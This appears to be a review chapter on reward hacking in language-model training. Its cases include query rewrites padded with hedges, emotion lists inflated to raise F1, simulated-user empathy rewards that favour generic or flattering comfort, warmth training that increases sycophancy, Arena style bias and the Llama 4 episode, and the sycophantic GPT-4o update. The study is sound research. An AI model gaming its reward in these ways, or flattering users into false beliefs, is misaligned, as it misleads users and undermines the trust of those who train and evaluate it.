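Length inflation can also occur under a tight length limit. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a system by TikTok engineers that rewrites search queries on a short-video platform. When someone watches a video and then searches, a model with 7 billion parameters uses the video to make the query more specific. Nobody can say for certain which rewrite is best, so the reward depends on how well the platform's relevance model matches the rewrite to videos that people clicked or ignored. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

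reward ≈ relevance to clicked videos ÷ relevance to ignored videos

During a pilot, query rewrites grew longer from week to week while the reward kept improving. The engineers found that the model had learned to add hedging clauses naming several possible meanings. For example, someone who has just watched a car review and searches for "jaguar" might get a rewrite that mentions jaguar prices, repairs and history. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to videos that share words with the query, and the clicked videos usually covered more meanings than the ignored ones. Adding meanings therefore increased the ratio of clicked-video scores to ignored-video scores, even though it made the query less informative about which meaning the person had in mind.

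The length limit hid part of the problem. The system cut each rewrite off at 30 tokens before scoring it, so a rewrite that would have run to 60 tokens earned the same reward as one with the same first 30. The limit also kept average length from rising much further, so the share of rewrites that hit the limit was a clearer warning than the average.

Wen and colleagues later trained two versions on the same week of data, one with a penalty for long and cut-off rewrites. By their formula, the penalty removes about 3% of the reward from a rewrite that hits the limit, but it lowered the share of such rewrites from 82% to 38% and the average length from 27.6 tokens to 22.9.

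The average relevance to clicked videos also rose, from 0.374 to 0.394. This is hard to reconcile with the engineers' explanation, because if hedges raised this score, removing them should have lowered it. The penalty may have improved the rewrites in other ways, or the difference may be specific to that week. The growth in length and the cut-off rewrites are well documented, but the explanation of why hedging raised the score depends mainly on the engineers' inspection.

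### Filler in reasoning text

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, groups verbosity with excessive politeness and formatting tricks as surface features that can raise a score more easily than a better answer can. The survey places fabricated reasoning in a separate category. Many reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whether that working is valid, invented or full of filler. In this setting, a passage is informative if it helps the model reach the right answer.

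Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" look like self-correction. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced them before reinforcement learning turned it into R1-Zero. On a question about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

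Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* counted these phrases in the output of several base models and found that most did not lead to a correct answer. Some could still be useful, because a model may check its work more often on hard problems, which it is also more likely to get wrong. Researchers would have to compare attempts at the same problem with and without checking to find out whether it helps.

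### When longer answers are better

Some tasks need long answers. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports eight attempts at each of 3,000 problems. Correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones, so a limit that suits easy problems would cut off many correct answers to hard ones. But this comparison across problems does not imply that another 5,000 tokens would improve an answer to an easy problem.

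In other tasks, each extra piece of text adds a separate part of the answer. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list the objects in crowded images. A good output that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a poor one that stops early may be a tenth as long. GRPO's division by length penalizes the long, complete answers by reducing the credit each of their tokens receives.

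Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that some growth in answer length during training is useful. Answers still lengthened under Dr. GRPO, which removes the bias towards long wrong answers, while the reward was rising. Under GRPO, but not Dr. GRPO, answers kept lengthening after the reward began to level off, and this later growth is much harder to attribute to better reasoning.

The most direct evidence on conversational replies comes from the longest-of-eight test, which compares answers to the same prompt without training the model to pad. The longest answer won 57% of comparisons on Stack's technical questions, a statistically significant gain. It won 48% on WebGPT's general questions and 52% on RLCD's conversations, no better than chance. Technical answers may benefit more because longer ones can include code or another step of the solution, although the simulated judges' bias toward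 longer answers could also have contributed.

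## Training experiments on emotional vocabulary and empathy scores

Training can inflate emotional vocabulary as well as length, especially when an extra emotional word might raise the score and carries little or no penalty. Emotional words differ from warmth, which is how friendly and caring a text seems, and from helpful support, which leaves a person better able to understand or cope with a problem. "I'm so sorry, that sounds heartbreaking" has emotional words and warmth but may not help. "Email the tutoring centre today and ask about a later slot" contains no emotional words but might help a student a great deal.

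### Listing emotions until one matches

The clearest case of emotional-word inflation comes from a model that names the emotions people express in videos. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, let the model use any words it could generate and compared its list with one from human annotators. Before comparing the lists, a program merges different forms of a word, then synonyms, and then related emotions that share a sector of an emotion wheel, a chart that sorts specific emotions into broader groups. It then calculates:

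precision = matching groups ÷ groups the model named

recall = matching groups ÷ groups the annotators named

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is the average F1 over five emotion wheels. When Lian and colleagues used it as a reward for GRPO, the model began to produce long lists of redundant emotional words.

Adding synonyms does not lower this score, because "sad, unhappy, sorrowful" counts as one group. A word from a new group can lower precision, but guessing often raises the expected score. Suppose the annotators named two groups and the model has found one of them, for an F1 of 0.67. A correct guess at the other raises F1 to 1, and a wrong guess lowers it to 0.50. A guess here raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

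Lian and colleagues tried three penalties. Each multiplies the score by a factor below 1 when the model names more emotions (n) than the annotators did (m). With two true words, the factors are:

| Words predicted | 1 ÷ (n − m + 1) | m ÷ n | log m ÷ log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Lian and colleagues call the logarithmic penalty the loosest, but for a list of three words it is slightly stricter than the simple ratio. If the annotators named only one emotion, log m is zero, so the formula as written gives no reward to any longer list, even one that includes the right answer.

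All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. On 532 test videos, the model scored 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. The slightly higher score for padded output could be due to chance, because Lian and colleagues repeated the runs with penalties but report only one run without. A model trained on the same videos without reinforcement learning scored 62.84. Most of the improvement over that score remained when the lists became shorter, so it did not come mainly from padding.

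The penalty may not have entirely eliminated surplus emotional terms. Lian and colleagues also tested a model on sentiment analysis, where a simple positive or negative label is enough, and its scores fell slightly. They attribute the drop partly to such terms, although this model's score of 68.05 on the main test matches that of the version with the logarithmic penalty.

In this recognition task, the words label what a video shows, and the score measures the labels' accuracy, not whether they would comfort anyone in a conversation. The experiment shows how a scoring rule can produce emotional-word inflation, but not how common that inflation is in chatbots. A survey score based on VADER creates an even stronger incentive to add emotional words, because synonyms add points.

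### Which single words score highest

A reward model learned from people's preferences is harder to inspect than a word-matching formula. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models on every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

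In one 2-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" scored highest, at 4.56, and "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss" were also near the top. Violent words, slurs and "pathologist" (−9.25) were near the bottom. Love is a reasonable answer to the question, so its high score does not by itself show a bias towards emotional words. Across the models, scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but a negatively worded question reversed this pattern.

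The effect of capital letters is harder to justify. The same model gave the best-scoring lower-case "love" 4.34, about 0.22 less than "LOVE", though both give the same answer. That difference would make "LOVE" nearly 80 times as likely relative to "love" as it was under the starting model, according to the earlier formula for the optimal policy with a penalty strength of 0.05. Capitals do not always raise the score, however, since "Wonder" scored higher than "WONDER".

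Christian and colleagues also found that the reward models overvalued common words, which is the opposite of the bias in a metric that rewards surprisal. The rankings differed widely between models, even between models from the same developer, so one may score emotional words highly while another does not. The study measured scores for words and did not train a policy on them. To test whether such a reward causes emotional-word inflation, researchers would need to compare the words a policy uses before and after training.

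### A simulated user's mood as the reward

Helpful support is harder to score than vocabulary because it depends on the person who receives it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used a language model to simulate that person. The simulated user has a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting advice or wanting someone to listen. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the user's next message. The reward for the conversation is:

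reward = final emotion score ÷ 100

Unlike AURA's reward, this one depends on the final score, so a remark can earn credit even if it helps only several turns later. It also does not count emotional words. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable", but it depends on a language model's judgement of a fictional person's feelings, which cannot be checked against an answer key as the solution to a mathematical problem can.

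They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. Its average score on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of simulated user, rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's score for everyday chat also rose, from 37.8 to 62.1, and it lost little of its ability in mathematics.

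The best version wrote out a plan before each reply. Models that did not plan tended to settle on safe replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone", which sound warm but fit almost any problem. Training with PPO also became unstable without planning. In a sample of 30 test conversations, the emotion score was 56.7 without planning and 79.7 with it.

The simulator may have encouraged generic comfort. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply misses the user's goal. They also built a stricter user that reveals less and reacts positively only when a reply addresses its goal. It responded positively to 33.1% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52.4% for the standard user. Training with the stricter user gave worse results, even on a test that used the stricter user:

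| Simulated user in training | Plans before replying | Score, standard test | Score, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Stricter | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Stricter | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict user gives a weak model too few positive reactions to learn from. A loophole in a reward can therefore be hard to close without removing the feedback the model needs to learn.

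Some simulated users also want things that may conflict with good advice. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants the chatbot to agree that they did nothing wrong, and in another 57 they want praise for what they did. The reward does not depend on whether the agreement or praise is deserved. Flattery would not work in every scenario, though, because in 132 the user wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong.

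Wang and colleagues argue that their model did not simply learn to write more. With PPO and planning, its output was at first shorter than without planning, and it grew only after the emotion scores had risen. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the early gains, but this doesn't rule out generic or flattering replies, which can be short. Praise and deeper empathy became much more common during training. Advice stayed rare, but the model seems to have learned to use it better, because the average effect of advice on the user's emotion score changed from −4.0 to positive.

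### Repeated comfort

A reply that helps once can become empty if the model gives it to everyone. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed that replies grew more repetitive late in reinforcement learning. Their model analyses the conversation, infers the person's emotional state and chooses a strategy before it replies. A reward model scores these three steps and the reply, so training targets the quality of support rather than the number of emotional words.

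To discourage repetition, Wang and colleagues reduce the reward for outputs that resemble others:

adjusted reward = reward ÷ ((1 + τ × similarity to history) × (1 + τ × similarity to other outputs))

The other outputs are the model's alternative attempts at the same turn. Similarity is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the texts, and τ is close to 0 for very short outputs and close to 1 for long ones. The low τ for short outputs protects greetings and goodbyes, which are naturally alike. Suppose τ is 1 and two outputs both earn the maximum reward of 3. The first has a similarity of 0.5 to the history and 0.8 to the other attempts, so its reward falls to 1.11. The second has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, so its reward falls only to 1.65.

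With this adjustment, a diversity score from language-model judges rose from 67.87 to 78.45, and the empathy score rose slightly, from 90.96 to 92.65. The model's score with RLVER-style simulated users rose from 73.50 to 85.07. However, its safety score fell from 96.28 to 91.64, possibly because some safety advice, such as urging a person in danger to contact emergency services, should be much the same every time.

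The published scores give less support to the claim that reinforcement learning caused the repetition. The fine-tuned model's diversity score rose from 62.61 to 67.87 after reinforcement learning without the adjustment. Replies may still have become more repetitive between the middle and the end of training, as Wang and colleagues observed.

The adjustment can also penalise useful repetition. The history includes the person's own messages, so a reply that repeats details from them may lose reward. "You said your manager moved the deadline twice" resembles the conversation more than "That must be hard", but it shows that the chatbot has registered the problem.

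### When the person's needs change

Whether comfort is appropriate can also change during a conversation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* that most existing methods apply the same reward criteria at every turn, although people's needs change. Someone may first want reassurance, then want to understand what happened, and finally want to decide what to do.

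Suppose a reward weights emotional validation at 0.6, understanding the situation at 0.3 and helping the person move forward at 0.1. A reassuring reply that scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 on these qualities gets a reward of 0.67, while a practical reply that scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.57. When the person asks what to do next, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would be more suitable, and would give the reassuring reply 0.35 and the practical one 0.73. If the original weights are fixed, the reassuring reply still gets the higher reward.

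The method that Huang and colleagues propose, CARE, trains a second model to write a new set of weights and detailed criteria at each turn. Human preferences between replies help to train this model, and a language model then scores replies against its criteria. One of the criteria's aims is to recognise emotions without "exaggerated or formulaic displays of empathy". In place of RLVER's original reward, CARE gave the following results, all from the same 7-billion-parameter starting model:

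| Test | Judge | Starting model | RLVER | RLVER with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.14 | 46.53 | 91.41 |
| SentientBench | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.55 | 53.12 | 98.85 |
| SentientBench | GPT-5.5 | 31.94 | 64.96 | 96.50 |
| EQBench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.53 | 44.23 | 55.88 |
| EQBench3 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.43 | 43.98 | 59.60 |
| EQBench3 | GPT-5.5 | 32.10 | 32.00 | 37.65 |
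| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.38 | 26.05 | 95.77 |
| EMPA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 15.95 | 14.65 | 83.54 |
| EMPA | GPT-5.5 | 22.97 | 19.19 | 38.44 |

RLVER's gains on SentientBench, the Sentient Benchmark from its own experiments, held up under three new judges, so they did not depend solely on the model that supplied the original reward. But they barely carried over to EQBench3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and the analysis of transcripts. Under two of the judges, RLVER scored below the starting model on EMPA, which measures how well support suits a particular person over a whole conversation. A model can therefore get much better at satisfying one kind of simulated user without a similar gain in emotional skill elsewhere.

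CARE improved all the scores, but its EMPA results warrant some caution. CARE's three kinds of empathy come from the researchers who created EMPA, so the reward and the test are based on the same view of good support. The gains on EQBench3 are smaller but still substantial.

Giving CARE's three kinds of empathy equal weights at every turn lowered the SentientBench score from 91.41 to 64.20, and replacing the detailed criteria with a fixed set lowered it to 41.62. Describing what would help in the particular situation therefore mattered more than changing the balance between comfort and advice. On average, validation had the largest weight until about the eighth turn, when understanding overtook it. The training conversations lasted only eight turns, so most of this shift came too late to affect them.

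Huang and colleagues also asked 15 people with backgrounds related to psychology to choose the best of three replies without knowing which model wrote each. They chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6%, and the reply from MICA, another training method, 23.9%. This is better evidence of helpful support than a simulated emotion score, although the raters were not the people seeking help. They chose MICA's and RLVER's replies about equally often even though MICA scored 78.98 on SentientBench and RLVER scored 46.53 with DeepSeek as the judge, so a large difference in an automatic score can mean little difference in human preference.

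### Warmer replies and more errors

A warm style can also make replies less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and facts. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The warmer style included expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal language and validating remarks, so it involved more than emotional words.

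The training did not optimise a warmth score, but the researchers used one to track progress. An earlier version of the work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, describes the metric, which compares how likely a text is in two settings according to the language model GPT-2:

warmth = log (probability after "The friend said" ÷ probability after "The stranger said")

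Human raters agreed that the trained models sounded warmer. The formula has no term for accuracy, so a false reply can score as high as an equally friendly true one.

The models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what the user's message contained:

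| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. This is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average increase for questions with nothing added.

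Longer replies do not explain these errors. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and the gap in errors was still 6.99 points after Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length. A developer who watched only for longer replies would have missed the problem. Standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics would mostly not have revealed it either, because the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge.

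As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain the warm models' errors. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. They compared only a sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so the rewriting could also have introduced mistakes.

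Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth and accuracy, but not whether people felt or coped better after reading the replies. A warm reply can be accurate and helpful. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement. Their results show only that warmth does not guarantee accuracy, and that some ways of increasing warmth can reduce accuracy.

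### Rewriting for engagement without training

Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, also increased errors in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, though less consistently. Repeated feedback can have a stronger effect, because the model can build on its own earlier text. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by having a language model revise social media posts to make them more engaging. Over successive rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic, even though the model did not change.

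In this loop, the model sees its earlier posts and tries to improve on them. Each draft can start from the last, unlike in best-of-n selection, so small changes can accumulate. If a slightly angrier post attracts more attention, it becomes the starting point for the next revision. A KL penalty during training cannot respond to this drift, which begins after training has finished. Testing a single reply could also miss it, so Pan and colleagues recommend testing models over more rounds of feedback.

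Their experiment measured engagement and toxicity, not emotional vocabulary, warmth or support. Toxicity and emotional vocabulary don't necessarily rise together. But the same kind of loop could inflate emotional vocabulary if an audience rewarded it, for instance if users' votes favoured a positive tone.

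## Observational evidence from user votes and deployed chatbots

On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots without knowing which models they are reading, users favour longer replies and a positive tone. The votes come from real people asking their own questions, so they are more realistic than the verdicts of simulated judges. But nobody assigns length or tone at random, so a cheerful, detailed reply may win for other reasons.

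### How votes become ratings

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, then learns the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear affect the ranking. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company called LMArena, and is now called Arena.

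Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, β:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B)))

A logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Reward models use the same formula. The site then converts the strengths into scores, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

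A model's strength, β, reflects everything that wins votes. If voters like long replies, a model that pads its answers can have the same β as one that gets more facts right.

### Adding length and formatting to the regression

In 2024, LMSYS, in *Does style matter?*, tried to separate these causes. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added four measures of style to the regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

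The four z values compare the two replies on length in tokens and on their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each starts as a relative difference, which LMSYS then normalises:

(A's count − B's count) ÷ (A's count + B's count)

A 520-token reply therefore counts as barely longer than a 500-token one (0.02), while a 40-token reply counts as much longer than a 20-token one (0.33).

Each γ measures the association between a style difference and winning, holding model strength and the other style differences constant. The coefficient for length was 0.249. If one unit is one standard deviation, a model that would otherwise win half its battles wins about 56% when its reply is longer by that amount. Each β now estimates how a model would do against an opponent whose replies matched its own in length and formatting.

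The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Replies with lists tend to be longer, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length. Omitting any other influence can distort a coefficient in the same way.

Style control changed several models' overall ranks in 2024:

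| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length had the larger coefficient. A model's change in rank depends on its own style as well as on voters' preferences.

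These models are long out of date, but Arena still uses the method. Arena switched its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings in August 2025 because, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control had become the default for chat. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025.

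In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it inserts into ordinary one-model chats, and it added two more terms to the regression. One corrects for voters' tendency to choose the reply on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when the earlier replies in the conversation came from a model by the same company.

### Sentiment control

By 2025, newer models on LMArena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. That April, the site's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to tone and emojis. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and labeled the tone of only the chatbot's replies, using five categories from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" included anger and sarcasm. A program counted the emojis.

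LMArena ran the regression with and without the controls for length and formatting:

| Feature | With length and formatting | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

Positive tones were associated with winning in both versions, but emojis were not associated with more wins once the regression included tone. Length had a coefficient of 0.2381, about eight times that of a very positive tone. That ratio doesn't show how much a cheerful rewrite of a particular reply would matter, because a coefficient also depends on how a feature is scaled and how often it varies.

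With all the controls in place, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

LMArena also calculated how often replies with one tone beat replies with another. Each row shows the percentage of wins against the tones in the columns:

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very negative** | | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
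| **Negative** | 35 | | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| **Neutral** | 46 | 64 | | 41 | 36 |
| **Positive** | 60 | 71 | 59 | | 45 |
| **Very positive** | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | |

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This figure isn't adjusted for length or for which model wrote the reply, so if stronger models tend to be more cheerful, some of the advantage comes from the model's strength.

Oddly, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena suggests that some users ask for harsh treatment, with prompts such as "Roast me", and vote for the chatbot that complies. Blunt replies can also be correct. LMArena's example of a very negative reply answers a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, and correctly calls the question nonsense. The result may also be partly chance. The published proportion, 0.539964, matches 304 wins in 563 battles.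 If both kinds of reply were equally likely to win, a sample of that size would show a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

LMArena concludes that voters tend to prefer emotional expression, whether positive or negative, to dry factual replies. The table only partly supports this, because mildly negative replies lost to neutral ones 64% of the time. Some of those losses may have little to do with tone. In LMArena's example of a negative reply, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then answers seven instead of the correct answer, one.

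The classifier judged overall tone and did not count emotional words. The votes therefore show that an enthusiastic tone is associated with winning, but not that adding words such as "love" or "heartbreaking" would win votes.

### The Llama 4 episode

Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models that fell under sentiment control, had already caused a dispute. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on the site. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this put it ahead of GPT-4o and just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the version on the site, which Meta had labelled as optimised for conversation, was not the one people could download.

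In an 8 April statement that Willison also quotes, the company behind the site said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of the site's policy did not match what the company expected from developers. The company published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked 32nd. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version to work well in conversation.

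The episode shows that two versions of a model can rank very differently with voters. The fall under sentiment control suggests that style contributed to the difference, but it is unclear how much came from length or enthusiasm, since Meta's tuning could also have made the replies more useful.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private models that Meta tested on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the highest scorer is applying best-of-n selection to whole models instead of single replies.

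Part of the winner's lead is luck, because each score comes from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Four other models ranked between the two. If 27 equally good versions all had that margin, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average.

The size of the real effect is disputed. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from 20 versions. Both figures can be right only if the versions differed much more in the first case. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation between versions arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived.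 It also pointed out that the difference between the identical models' scores was within the expected noise.

Both sides have a stake in the matter. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to the site, and Arena earns money by evaluating models for AI companies.

New votes correct for luck but not for a bias that all voters share. If voters prefer a version that gives the same facts as the others in a warmer tone, its lead will persist however many people vote. Arena argues that private testing helps companies find their best models, which is true if the most popular version is also the best. If the versions differ mainly in style, the company has selected the style that voters like.

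Singh and colleagues also found signs that developers can train models to suit Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The change had little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

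Private testing continues under stricter rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, lets any developer test several unreleased versions, subject to the site's capacity. The score of a model tested this way stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A company that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

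### The GPT-4o update

Arena's votes affect a model only if its developers act on them. OpenAI used its users' reactions directly in training an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

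In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, added that the GPT‑4o update had introduced a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

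Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest reply earns more, 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply earns more, 0.70 to 0.60. A signal that does no harm at a low weight can therefore reverse what the model learns at a higher weight, even if neither signal changes.

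OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem for different reasons:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they partly measured what the training had rewarded.
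- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

The second check has the same weakness as the test of AURA, where one score served as both reward and outcome.

This is the clearest case here of a deployed chatbot getting worse after its developers rewarded a proxy for user satisfaction. The evidence on the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over problems such as sycophancy, even when metrics look good.

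### Conversation length as a target

Some companies reward chatbots for keeping people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes one case, on Chai, an app whose users chat with AI characters for company and entertainment. The researchers trained a reward model on labels collected automatically from users' behaviour, then used it to reject low-scoring candidate replies before users saw them.

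The study measured success by mean conversation length and tested its method on groups of 10,000 new users a day. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. Because the test compared groups of users, it gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than Arena's votes do.

The rise in retention suggests that many users enjoyed the longer conversations. But neither retention nor conversation length measures whether they learned anything or felt better afterwards. For an information service, a longer conversation may even be a bad sign. A student who asks for the tutoring centre's hours can leave after one clear reply, but sends two more messages if the reply is vague.

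### Dialogue scores and purchases

Companies can also judge a conversation by what the customer does next. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI judge's quality scores correlated with purchases on a Chinese matchmaking platform. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children.

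In a pilot with 14 conversations, the AI agent's conversations scored slightly higher on average than those of the human agents, but none of the AI agent's conversations led to a purchase. Chen and colleagues later attributed most of this apparent link between higher scores and fewer sales to their sample. They had taken the human conversations from completed sales and picked the AI ones for high engagement, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether quality scores work.

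The main study used 60 conversations by human agents, 25 of which had led to a purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 rated each on seven qualities. The rank correlations with purchase were:

| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing (judging when to press on or wait) | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
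| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 0.272 |

Only the first two remained significant after a correction for testing seven qualities. The total did worse than either because it also included qualities with little connection to purchases. Pacing's link with purchases grew slightly stronger when the analysis controlled for the number of messages, so pacing was not just a stand-in for length.

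Empathy may still be useful despite its weak result, because a study of this size would probably miss a true correlation below about 0.35. Timing may also matter. In seven of ten AI conversations that Chen and colleagues examined, the agent expressed empathy and then immediately sent a purchase link. An AI judge might score the sympathetic sentence highly while the parent notices only the sales pitch.

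A customer's interest might also raise the agent's scores. A parent who already wants to buy will answer questions readily, which makes the agent look skilled at finding out what customers need. A purchase is itself a proxy, because it does not show that the service helped anyone find a partner.

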